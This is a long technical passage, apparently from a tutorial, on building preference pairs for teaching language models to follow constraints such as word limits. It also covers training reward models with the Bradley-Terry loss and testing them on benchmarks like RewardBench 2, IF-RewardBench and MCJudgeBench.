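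This version has 46 words and the same first sentence as the original. An identical opening cancels out of the DPO loss, so training concentrates on what comes after it. Corrections for length are less tidy than a new final sentence because they have to remove material. The data also need prompts that set a minimum length, where the correction is the longer response, so that the actor doesn't just learn to write less.

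Because the refiner is a language model, SPaR can also handle tone. If a response opened with "Vaccines are basically a practice run for your body", the refiner could rewrite that sentence and leave the rest unchanged. However, a refiner that miscounts words will approve a correction that is still too long.

After three rounds of 10,000 prompts each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct surpassed GPT-4-Turbo's average of 81.3% on IFEval, with no loss on general benchmarks. A later reproduction on other models, described below, produced much less favourable results.

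### Changing the prompt

Input-output preference optimisation (IOPO) trains on pairs of prompts for which the same two responses swap labels. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, start with a prompt and a response that obeys it. A model then adds, deletes or revises constraints so that the response no longer complies, and answers the altered prompt. The team keeps an answer only if the model, acting as judge, gives it full marks. For the vaccine prompt, revising the word limit could give these four combinations:

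| Prompt | 45-word explanation | 80-word explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | Match | Mismatch |
| At least 60 words | Mismatch | Match |

Call the prompts *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the responses *y*₁ and *y*₂. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the logarithm of the policy's probability of *y* given *x*, minus the same quantity for the reference model, multiplied by a constant. DPO on the original prompt increases *s*(*x*₁, *y*₁) − *s*(*x*₁, *y*₂). IOPO increases a difference that involves all four combinations:

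[*s*(*x*₁, *y*₁) + *s*(*x*₂, *y*₂)] − [*s*(*x*₁, *y*₂) + *s*(*x*₂, *y*₁)]

If the policy comes to favour the 45-word explanation equally under both prompts, *s*(*x*₁, *y*₁) and *s*(*x*₂, *y*₁) rise by the same amount. The two terms have opposite signs in the objective, so the total does not change. The policy can improve on this objective only if its preference depends on the prompt.

In the team's experiments, IOPO's largest advantage over DPO was on IFEval, where strict all-constraints accuracy was 59.9% against 52.7% for Qwen2-7B, and 78.2% against 71.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the other three benchmarks the gains were between 0.7 and 3.0 points. The comparison isn't quite fair to DPO, because its rejected responses came from a model told to write a worse answer, and such answers may not resemble the mistakes models really make. The team therefore also trained DPO on IOPO's prompts and responses,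 arranged as two ordinary pairs with opposite labels. IOPO still did better, so the joint objective seems to contribute something beyond the data. IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO, and training took 34 hours, compared with 26 for DPO.

When IOPO alters a prompt by deleting or adding a constraint, it can wrongly treat an obedient response as disobedient. After a deletion, any response that obeyed the original prompt still obeys the new one. For example, a formal explanation of 45 words obeys a prompt that asks only for a formal tone. After an addition, such as a requirement to use the word "antibodies", any response that obeys the new prompt also obeys the original. A final check by the model may catch such cases, but the team did not check the training set by hand. Revising a constraint so that it conflicts with the original avoids both problems.

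Another method, MuSC, uses deletion in a sounder way. According to Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, MuSC splits a prompt into its constraints, removes some at random, and has a model answer both the full and reduced prompts. The answer to the reduced prompt becomes the rejected response for the full prompt. Without the word limit, a model will often explain vaccines in more than 50 words. When it doesn't, both responses obey the full prompt, so it is safer to run a verifier on these pairs too.

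### Cross-Relational Preference Learning

Li and colleagues (August 2026) start from the set of responses that each version of a prompt allows. For two versions, one set can contain the other, the sets can partly overlap, so that they share some responses but each has others of its own, or they can be disjoint, with no response in common. Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods ignored these relations or used only disjoint sets, so the models saw too few kinds of variation in a constraint.

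For the limit of 50 words, the altered versions might be:

| Relation | Altered constraint | Responses that satisfy both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Containment, narrower | At most 30 words | Up to 30 words |
| Containment, wider | At most 80 words | Up to 50 words |
| Partial overlap | 40 to 70 words | 40 to 50 words |
| Disjoint | At least 60 words | None |

A strong model, DeepSeek v3.1, first splits each prompt into constraints that code can check, which again excludes requirements such as a formal tone. It writes altered versions of each constraint for all three relations, and a separate verifier for every constraint. Each verifier must judge at least five of six test cases correctly. A response counts as obedient only if it passes every verifier for its prompt.

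The method then draws responses from the different regions. For partial overlap, suppose that it has explanations of 30, 45 and 65 words. These give four pairs:

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | 30 words | 65 words |
| At most 50 words | 45 words | 65 words |
| 40 to 70 words | 65 words | 30 words |
| 40 to 70 words | 45 words | 30 words |

The 30-word and 65-word explanations swap labels, as in IOPO. The 45-word explanation is chosen both times, which shows the model that changing a limit does not always change which responses are acceptable. Using two limits, one contained within the other, gives finer distinctions. For example, a 45-word explanation satisfies a limit of 50 words but fails a limit of 30.

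Li and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 12,000 examples per method. One version of their method used 433 of IFEval's prompts for training and kept the other 108 for testing. Another used 2,000 prompts from IFBench's training set. The main baseline, rejection sampling, simply samples responses and sorts them with a verifier. The table gives all-constraints accuracy after DPO, in per cent. Li and colleagues wrote the altered prompts with their own method.

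| Model and training data | IFEval, 108 prompts | IFBench | Altered prompts | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 71.2 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 50.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 75.7 | 24.8 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| AutoIF | 74.1 | 31.3 | 43.5 | 52.5 |
| Cross-relational, IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| Cross-relational, IFBench prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 | 54.0 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 80.6 | 22.5 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
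| Rejection sampling | 81.5 | 23.8 | 57.5 | 46.8 |
| AutoIF | 84.3 | 35.7 | 55.0 | 49.3 |
| Cross-relational, IFEval prompts | 88.0 | 36.4 | 65.0 | 55.1 |
| Cross-relational, IFBench prompts | 88.7 | 34.4 | 66.5 | 57.2 |

Both versions beat rejection sampling on every test with both models. The 90.7% on IFEval is the most striking score but the least informative, because the 108 test prompts use the same 25 constraint templates as the 433 training prompts. It measures how well the model learned familiar constraints, not how well it handles unseen ones.

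IFBench is a better test of the version trained on IFEval prompts, which roughly ties with AutoIF on that benchmark. It leads by 0.7 points on both models, about two prompts out of 294, but trails slightly on per-constraint accuracy. The altered prompts favour the method because the same procedure produced them. The FollowBench scores are more persuasive because many of the benchmark's constraints are of kinds that the training data did not cover, and both models improved by 3.6 to 6.6 points.

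The rejection sampling baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. Its chosen responses came from DeepSeek v3.1 and its rejected ones from the model being trained. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this arrangement on general chat and reasoning tasks, and the model averaged 15.9 on three benchmarks, against 29.4 when either source could supply either response. The model probably learned to tell the two sources apart, which is easier than learning what made a response better. The same shortcut could explain why rejection sampling lowered FollowBench scores by almost five points in the table.

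Li and colleagues reproduced SPaR in a separate comparison where each model generated its own training responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, SPaR raised IFBench accuracy from 26.5% to 33.7%, slightly ahead of the cross-relational method, but lowered FollowBench accuracy from 50.9% to 29.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, it gained 5 points on IFBench and lost 8 on FollowBench. This doesn't refute the original result, because a rival team's reproduction can miss settings that matter, but it does suggest that minimal corrections alone don't guarantee broad improvement.

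When the team left out one relation at a time, IFEval accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to between 82.9% and 85.9%. Leaving out disjoint sets caused the largest drop, but the relations differed by about three test prompts, so the ranking is uncertain. Newer models may have less to gain. Training on IFBench prompts raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 89.4% to 89.8% on IFEval and from 25.6% to 28.5% on IFBench.

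### Which pairs teach the most

These methods differ in several ways, so comparing their scores doesn't show which features of a pair matter. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, varied the features one at a time. They generated 48,000 prompts, each with four to six constraints from a list of 23. All 23 had verifiers and none came from IFEval. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, then tested it on IFEval and on harder prompts that combined four to six of IFEval's constraints. The scores below are all-constraints accuracy.

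Their first experiment tested whether it helps for both responses in a pair to share an opening. They drew one set of pairs from 64 independent responses to each prompt and the other from a tree search. In the tree search, the model wrote a response in stages and tried several continuations at each stage, so both responses in a pair began with the same text. Shared openings gave better IFEval scores in 11 of the 16 configurations in the main results, usually by less than a point. They helped most when the two responses were close in quality. When prompts had four constraints and the chosen response met all four while the rejected one met three, IFEval accuracy was 79.6% with shared openings and 76.7% without. This fits the reasoning behind SPaR, since irrelevant differences do the most harm when the relevant difference is small. Kim and colleagues still concluded that the benefit does not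 usually justify the complexity of tree search.

The contrast between the responses had a larger effect. The table shows results for independently sampled responses to four-constraint prompts, with the size of the training set held constant:

| Constraints met by chosen response | Constraints met by rejected response | IFEval | Harder four-constraint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 79.2% | 37.5% |
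| 4 | 2 | 77.4% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 3 | 74.1% | 33.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 79.0% | 39.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 78.7% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 74.6% | 33.6% |

Training on pairs that differed by three constraints gave an IFEval score about five points higher than training on pairs that differed by one. Chosen responses that missed one constraint worked about as well as those that met all four. Combining pairs with large and small differences sometimes worked better still, though Kim and colleagues describe those results as somewhat mixed.

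The last experiment compared training on easier prompts, with four constraints, and harder prompts, with six. When the paired responses were independent and differed by three constraints, the easier prompts gave better results on both IFEval (79.7% against 77.8%) and the six-constraint test (14.3% against 12.3%). When the paired responses shared an opening and had the same contrast, the two kinds of prompt gave nearly identical results on the six-constraint test (14.4% and 14.5%). Six-constraint prompts are also harder to use in practice, because sampled responses rarely meet enough of the constraints to serve as the chosen one.

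### Does the chosen response matter more than the contrast?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the contrast experiment. They argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines how well DPO works, while the rejected response matters much less. For a given prompt, let π_w(*y*) and π_l(*y*) be the probabilities of response *y* among the chosen and rejected responses. They show that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

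π_ref(*y*) × [π_w(*y*) / π_l(*y*)]^(1/β)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is the constant that controls how far the policy may move from it. The ratio is high only for responses that are common among the chosen ones. If two sets of rejected responses differ only in responses that almost never appear among the chosen ones, they lead to similar policies. The derivation assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are independent of each other, which is not true of SPaR's corrections or of pairs with shared openings.

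To test this, the team used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs of chosen and rejected responses. On the UltraFeedback collection of prompts, using the best response as the chosen one instead of a low-ranked one raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general appeal, from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response had less effect, and scores stayed between 33.6 and 36.5.

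The results for instruction following are less clear. Changing the chosen responses in UltraFeedback moved IFEval accuracy by 1.6 points, about as much as changing the rejected ones, which moved it by 1.4. With prompts from another collection, Open Assistant 2, better chosen responses raised IFEval accuracy from 66.5% to 72.3%, while changing the rejected ones moved it by only 1.3 points. However, all of those models scored below the 74.3% that the model had achieved before DPO, so choosing generally better responses does not reliably teach a model to obey constraints.

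Much of the conflict between the two studies comes from how they measure "quality". Kim and colleagues count the constraints a response meets, while Pan and colleagues use a reward model's overall score, which may be high for an elegant explanation of vaccines that exceeds the word limit. Both studies found that a model learns little from responses that are too similar. They also agree, in effect, that the chosen response must be reasonably good, since Kim and colleagues never used one that missed more than one constraint. They still disagree about whether a worse rejected response helps once the chosen one is good. The experiments by Kim and colleagues are more relevant to data meant to teach constraints.

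*AIR*, by He and colleagues, supports part of each position. A judge model scored responses from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by more than 9 points on average, which agrees with Pan and colleagues. Gaps of 2 or 3 points between the two responses worked better than gaps of 1 or of 4 and above. The contrast experiment showed no similar poor result for very large gaps, but a gap in overall quality is different from a gap in constraints met. A response that scores 2 out of 9 may be nonsense, while one that meets only one of four constraints may still answer the request well.

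The two studies also differ on pairing a stronger model's chosen responses with the trained model's own rejected ones. He and colleagues found that this pairing ruined performance. Pan and colleagues found that it worked about as well as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, raising the AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7 to 37.6 on UltraFeedback. However, IFEval accuracy hardly changed, rising from 74.3% to 74.5%. Neither result supports using this pairing to teach constraints.

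*AIR* also examined which prompts to use. The team collected five responses to each prompt from different models and measured how much their scores varied. Prompts with low variance gave the best results on every benchmark, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests. The team suggests that such prompts make the model learn subtle distinctions instead of relying on obvious errors. This is compatible with the finding that moderately difficult prompts teach more than very difficult ones. For constraints, however, the filter could remove useful prompts. If some models obey a word limit, others ignore it, and the judge scores them accordingly, the variance will be high and the filter would discard a prompt that separates obedient responses from disobedient ones.

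Rewriting weak prompts may be better than discarding them. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) found that unclear prompts lowered the quality of both the best and the worst responses a model produced. When they had GPT-4o clarify the prompts before generating pairs, Llama-3-8B's win rate on MT-Bench, a test of general chat, rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. Filtering out the weak examples lowered it to 34.1%. In a human evaluation, 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept their core intent. Constraint data would need a stricter standard, because a rewrite that changed "at most 50 words" to "briefly" would preserve the intent but leave the verifier checking a limit no longer in the prompt.

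### Checking a constructed dataset

It is worth having people check a sample of the verifiers' passes and failures before training, because a false pass can make a disobedient response the chosen one, and a false failure can make an obedient response the rejected one. Li and colleagues compared three ways of checking responses to the 108 IFEval test prompts, using IFEval's own verifiers as the standard. Of these responses, 81 were obedient and 27 were not.

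| Method | Obedient responses wrongly failed | Disobedient responses wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| One generated verifier per constraint | 15 of 81 | 0 of 27 |
| One generated verifier for the whole prompt | 34 of 81 | 0 of 27 |
| Judge model | 29 of 81 | 4 of 27 |

Separate verifiers were clearly the most accurate, but they still wrongly failed almost one obedient response in five. They passed none of the 27 disobedient responses, but with so small a sample the true rate of false passes could be as high as about 10%. A larger sample should include difficult cases, such as hyphenated words, headings and introductory lines, which may or may not count towards a word limit.

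A correct label doesn't guarantee a useful pair, so developers should also look for irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected responses. They can compare average length, use of lists, opening phrases and the model that wrote each response. A more general test is to train a small classifier to pick the chosen response without seeing the prompt. If it is right much more than half the time, the policy may be able to learn the same shortcut. The classifier should do no better than chance on pairs in which the same two responses swap labels. It may do better on the overlap pairs, because a response that satisfies both versions of the prompt is always the chosen one. People should also read some chosen responses to check that they answer the request, since a response such as "Vaccines prevent disease" meets a 50-word limit but barely explains anything.

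Finally, developers should count the pairs for each type of constraint. AutoIF and the cross-relational method leave out tone, audience and anything else that code can't check, and these gaps don't show up in a verifier's pass rate. Judge models can help fill them, for example by scoring responses against a checklist. The count should separate single constraints from combinations, and minimum limits from maximum ones. The second distinction matters for pairs built by adding length limits to existing prompts. Developers should also keep some constraint types out of the training data so that they can test the policy on unfamiliar ones, as IFBench does.

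## Training a reward model and testing whether it notices broken constraints

In RLHF, a developer who has preference pairs next trains the reward model on them. The model should give a response a lower score when it breaks a constraint. Whether it learns to do so depends largely on what else differs between the chosen and rejected responses.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. At each token of a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far, and its final layer converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. The developer replaces that layer with a much smaller one that produces a single number. The model then processes the prompt followed by the response, and its output at the last token is the response's score.

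The InstructGPT team built its reward model from a model it had already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the assistant had 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

How well a reward model handles constraints depends partly on the model it is trained from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points and tested how often each gave its top score to the only one of four responses that met a constraint. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B did so 36.2% of the time when they started from the base model and 44.4% when they started from the finished assistant. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B had the same two scores. The test had only 160 prompts, so the eight-point gap is about 13 prompts, but it is more believable because it appeared in two model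 families.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A label records only which response is better, so training needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of someone preferring the chosen response to the rejected one is

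exp(*r*_chosen) / [exp(*r*_chosen) + exp(*r*_rejected)] = σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which converts any number into a probability. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)

Take the prompt that asks for an explanation of vaccines in at most 50 words, with the 45-word response chosen and the 82-word response rejected. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The model then predicts a 69% preference for the shorter response, and the loss is 0.37. Widening the gap to 2.0 lowers the loss:

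| 45-word score | 82-word score | Gap | Predicted preference for 45 words | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to one minus the predicted probability. The push is more than twice as strong at a gap of −0.8 as at 0.8, so pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence.

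Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the loss does not show whether a response is good in absolute terms. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that a response obeyed the prompt, because both responses in the pair may have broken the limit, one less badly than the other.

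The single score also puts obedience on the same scale as every other quality. If keeping to the limit adds 0.8 to a score and extra detail adds 1.0, the reward model will score the 82-word explanation higher. A developer who wants obedience to come first needs a reward model in which breaking a constraint lowers the score by more than any likely gain in polish raises it.

### Learning from a whole ranking

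An InstructGPT ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit, fitting the training responses at the expense of new ones.

The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking together. The model scored each response once, and the average loss over the pairs contributed to a single update. This took less computation and gave better accuracy on new comparisons. Averaging also stopped a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

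Many developers still train reward models for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Malik and colleagues found that more passes sometimes help. Eight of their 18 best models, one for each combination of starting model and training data, had trained for two passes.

### How the loss can fall when the model ignores the constraint

A reward model receives the prompt and the response, but it can lower the loss without using the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that different examples in a dataset usually contain different pairs of responses. The model can therefore widen the reward gap in each pair by learning which responses tend to win, whatever the prompt.

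Suppose that a developer collects pairs for prompts with word limits, and the obedient response is the shorter one in 80% of them. A reward model that only counts words will be right 80% of the time. Its best strategy is to put every shorter response ahead by 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 80%. The average loss is then

−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50

compared with 0.69 for guessing. The developer would see the loss fall and accuracy reach 80%, although the model had not used any of the limits. (Human comparisons often favour longer responses, which creates the opposite shortcut.)

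If the disobedient responses come from a weaker model, the reward model can learn another shortcut, which is to prefer better-written responses. A subtler shortcut is to prefer responses that stay on topic. When the rejected responses drift off the subject, the reward model has to use enough of the prompt to identify the subject, such as vaccines, but it can still pick the preferred response without checking the word limit.

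Mao and colleagues found signs of this neglect in QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and scored them again after replacing each prompt with a randomly chosen one. The gaps between the scores in each pair stayed centred near their original values. This shows that the gaps depended largely on qualities of the responses, but it doesn't prove that the model was unable to detect constraints. With a random prompt, both responses are usually off topic, so it is reasonable to score the better-written one higher. A stricter test would change only the constraint and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

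Their remedy divides each gap into a prompt-free part, which stays the same under every prompt, and a prompt-related part. Suppose the 45-word explanation scores 0.8 higher than the other response under "at most 50 words" and still scores 0.6 higher under "at least 60 words". If both prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free part is 0.7, and the limit moves the gap by only 0.1 in either direction. During training, the method updates the model on pairs with small prompt-free gaps and puts the others back for later. Mao and colleagues report that the resulting reward models outperformed strong baselines on general benchmarks, which were not specific to constraints.

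*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead adds training pairs that include responses borrowed from other prompts. If only one response in a pair belongs to the prompt, *RRM* labels it the winner, and if neither does, it labels the pair a tie. Ties discourage the model from preferring a response for its length or formatting alone. The added pairs raised accuracy on RewardBench, an older general test of reward models, from 80.61% to 84.15%. However, both vaccine explanations would beat a borrowed soup recipe, so these pairs teach the model to match topics but teach it little about word limits.

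A more recent method has a similar limitation. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response, then use the reconstruction error as an extra signal in the Bradley-Terry loss. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. The decoder distinguished original responses from stylistic rewrites 87.7% of the time, but it was near chance at distinguishing chosen responses from rejected ones. Both vaccine explanations make it easy to guess that the prompt was about vaccines, but neither gives much indication that it set a 50-word limit.

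### Pairs that make the constraint matter

Pairs in which the same two responses swap labels, as in IOPO, are also the most direct way to stop a reward model from ignoring a constraint. A model that ignores the limit has the same gap *g* under "at most 50 words" and "at least 60 words", so its average loss over the two pairs is

½[−log σ(*g*) − log σ(−*g*)]

The average loss is lowest at *g* = 0, where it equals 0.69, the same as guessing. With a gap of 0.8, the loss is 0.37 under the first prompt and 1.17 under the second, for an average of 0.77. The more strongly the model prefers short explanations in general, the higher its average loss.

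Even with swapped labels, the model could learn that "at most" favours the shorter response and "at least" the longer one, without comparing the length with the number. To prevent this, some pairs should keep the wording and change only the number. For example, both explanations satisfy "at most 100 words", so the 82-word one can be the preferred response because it is more informative.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also reuses responses. It reverses any constraints in the prompt that a response fails, so that the response meets all of them and can serve as the chosen one. For the 82-word explanation, "at most 50 words" would become "more than 50 words". The method needs only two responses that differ on some constraint, which makes pairs easier to find when prompts are complex.

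The dataset also needs pairs in which the response that breaks the constraint is as fluent as the one that follows it, such as those SPaR makes by minimal correction. If the prompt requires the word "antibodies", the rejected response could be the same explanation with "immune proteins" in its place. The reward model then can't use fluency to tell which response is preferred. The dataset still needs the swapped pairs, and some prompts should forbid "antibodies", because a model trained only on pairs where the preferred response contains the word could learn to reward it regardless of the prompt.

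### Picking out the one obedient response

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset cannot show whether a reward model has learned a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those pairs too. RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, therefore tests precise instruction following as one of its six domains. Malik and colleagues took 160 unreleased prompts written by real chatbot users and added a constraint of the kinds used in IFBench to each. They used verifiers to check which responses met the constraint, then grouped one that did with three that did not. They also checked by hand that meeting the constraint had not made the response worse in other ways.

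In one example, a user asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected responses explain the Greek word just as well but put emojis only at the end of a paragraph. The reward model passes if it gives the highest score to the response that follows the emoji instruction, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

The scores below compare this test with Focus, another RewardBench 2 domain, where rejected responses answer a slightly different question or are otherwise off target. The general language models acted as judges, and the others are dedicated reward models.

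| Model | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 61.9% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 57.5% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 41.9% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9% | 86.5% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2% | 95.4% |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B, from the same developer as the model Mao and colleagues examined, almost always picked the response that answered the right question, but was only 12 points above chance at picking the one that obeyed the constraint. One would expect this from a reward model that had learned to match topics. Even the best score, 66.3%, means that the reward model preferred the response that broke the constraint about one time in three. The models date from 2025. The test used 160 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

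The team's own reward models scored between 31.9% and 45.0% when built on a finished or partly trained assistant. With the same combined training data, the version built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 41.9%, slightly below the 8B version's 44.4%. Training data sometimes mattered more than model size. The version built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 31.9% when trained on either of two preference collections alone and 44.4% when trained on both.

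### Ranking responses to prompts with several constraints

RewardBench 2 adds one checkable constraint to each prompt, but real instructions often contain several, including some that no program can check. IF-RewardBench, which Wen and colleagues released in March 2026, covers these cases with 842 instructions, averaging 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. Of the instructions, 393 are single exchanges, 202 are longer conversations and 247 include a system prompt, which gives a developer's standing instructions for the whole conversation.

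A single model wrote eight responses to each instruction, which limits differences in style and writing quality that could reveal the better response. Two of the 22 student annotators independently marked whether each response met each constraint that had no existing verifier, and an inspector resolved disagreements.

The team then applied a strict rule to turn these marks into preferences. One response beats another only if it is no worse on any constraint and better on at least one. Take three responses to the vaccine prompt:

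| Response | At most 50 words | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met |
| B | Broken | Met |
| C | Met | Broken |

A beats both B and C, but neither B nor C is preferred over the other, because the prompt does not show which constraint matters more. Annotators also removed pairs that remained ambiguous, such as those in which the losing response was better written. They kept 71.2% of the pairs, or 9,145 preferences. The winner is the longer response in 49.35% of them, so length would not help a reward model pick the winner.

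Wen and colleagues measured rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when a judge puts every pair in the right order, 0 when it does no better than chance and −1 when it gets every pair backwards. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.6 means about 80% of pairs are in the right order.

They used two tasks, whose headline scores are easy to confuse. In the first, the judge received a checklist of the constraints and marked each one. People scored 0.755, the best judge model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609, and the best open model, GLM-4.6, scored 0.422. In the second, the judge compared or scored whole responses without a checklist. This is the only task that dedicated reward models can do, and the best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.133, which means that it ordered only about 57% of pairs correctly. There is no human score for this task, so the fairest comparison is with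 Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 0.513 without the checklist.

The same Skywork model scored highest on the precise-instruction test in RewardBench 2. It probably did poorly here because the prompts have more constraints, both responses in a pair may fail some of them, and some requirements, such as tone, are ones its training data covered less well.

Even the better judges were much worse at finding broken constraints than at confirming met ones. Wen and colleagues measured both with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 on met constraints and 0.681 on broken ones, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.853 and 0.336. People also did worse on broken constraints, but the gap was smaller: they scored 0.923 and 0.744.

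Judges were most reliable on numerical and format constraints. They were least reliable on constraints of style and situation, such as writing for a particular audience, where their accuracy was also furthest below people's. They ranked responses less accurately when there were more constraints and when stronger models had written the responses. A reward model that works on an early version of an assistant may therefore become less useful as the assistant improves.

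System prompts caused a more serious problem. Without a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.589 on single exchanges to 0.489 on cases with a system prompt, and the Skywork model fell from 0.153 to 0.039. About a fifth of the system-prompt cases came from a benchmark in which the developer's instructions often conflict with the user's. When they conflict, judges should favour the response that follows the developer, but the Skywork model scored −0.489 on this subset, ranking about three-quarters of the pairs in the wrong order. Only Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini scored above zero. Using most of these models as the reward would train an assistant to drop the developer's instructions whenever a user contradicted them.

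Wen and colleagues also tested whether better judging leads to better responses. They generated eight responses to each of 300 new instructions and had every judge pick the best. Without a checklist, GPT-5 mini's choices met 85.7% of the constraints and the Skywork model's met 81.7%. The choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose rankings did not correlate with the human labels, met 79.6%. Random choice would probably do about as well, so the Skywork model's scores added only about two percentage points.

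### Judging one constraint at a time

An accuracy score can obscure the weakness at finding violations. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) had judge models assess 653 constraints from 141 instructions. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one response to each instruction, and people labelled every constraint as met, partly met or broken. The benchmark tests prompted judge models, not trained reward models, but developers often use such judges to label the pairs used to train reward models.

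One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two sentences and both are grammatical, so it meets two of the three constraints, but "near", "lone" and "tree" break the third.

Of the 653 constraints, the responses met 555, partly met 33 and broke 65. A judge that labelled every constraint "met" would be 85.0% accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate judge, at 85.8%, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning scored 80.9%.

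The judges still had some use, because always answering "met" would find no violations. Macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight, is more informative than accuracy. Always answering "met" would score about 0.31, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest at 0.637. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning had almost the same accuracy as the leader, 85.5%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.518. Most judges marked partly met constraints as met more often than they recognised them as partial, so a response with four of five required sections could easily get full credit.

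Lee and colleagues also tested whether verdicts stayed the same when they should. They made 201 rewrites that changed the wording or sentence order of responses without affecting any label, and people checked each one. These rewrites changed 3.6% to 7.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Rearranging or reformatting the judge's prompt changed 2.9% to 10.5%. When the team repeated the same evaluation five times with random sampling, the share of constraints with inconsistent verdicts ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B.

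Reasoning before the verdict improved macro-F1 for all four models tested with and without it, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite less consistent. For most judges, repeated verdicts varied most on instructions with only two constraints, so more constraints did not make verdicts less stable. This doesn't contradict the finding from IF-RewardBench, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

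### A test routine for a new reward model

These results suggest a sequence of tests that a developer can run before using a new reward model to train an assistant. The test that needs the fewest resources is best run first, because a model that fails it needs different training data, whatever its other scores.

1. Score the same two responses under two versions of a constraint that should reverse their order, and pass the reward model only if it gets both orders right. Random guessing passes 25% of these cases. A model that ignores the constraint passes none, since its preference never changes. Some cases should change only the number in a limit, to catch a model that reacts to "at most" or "at least" alone.

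2. Score equally fluent violations. These should include near misses, such as 48 and 53 words for a limit of 50, as well as missing keywords and the wrong tone. Report accuracy separately for constraint types that the training data left out.

3. Break the results down by type of constraint, by number of constraints and by whether there is a system prompt. Conflicts between a developer and a user need their own score, because an average can hide a model that gets most of them backwards. With 160 cases in a group, the margin of error is about eight points either way, and with 400 it is about five.

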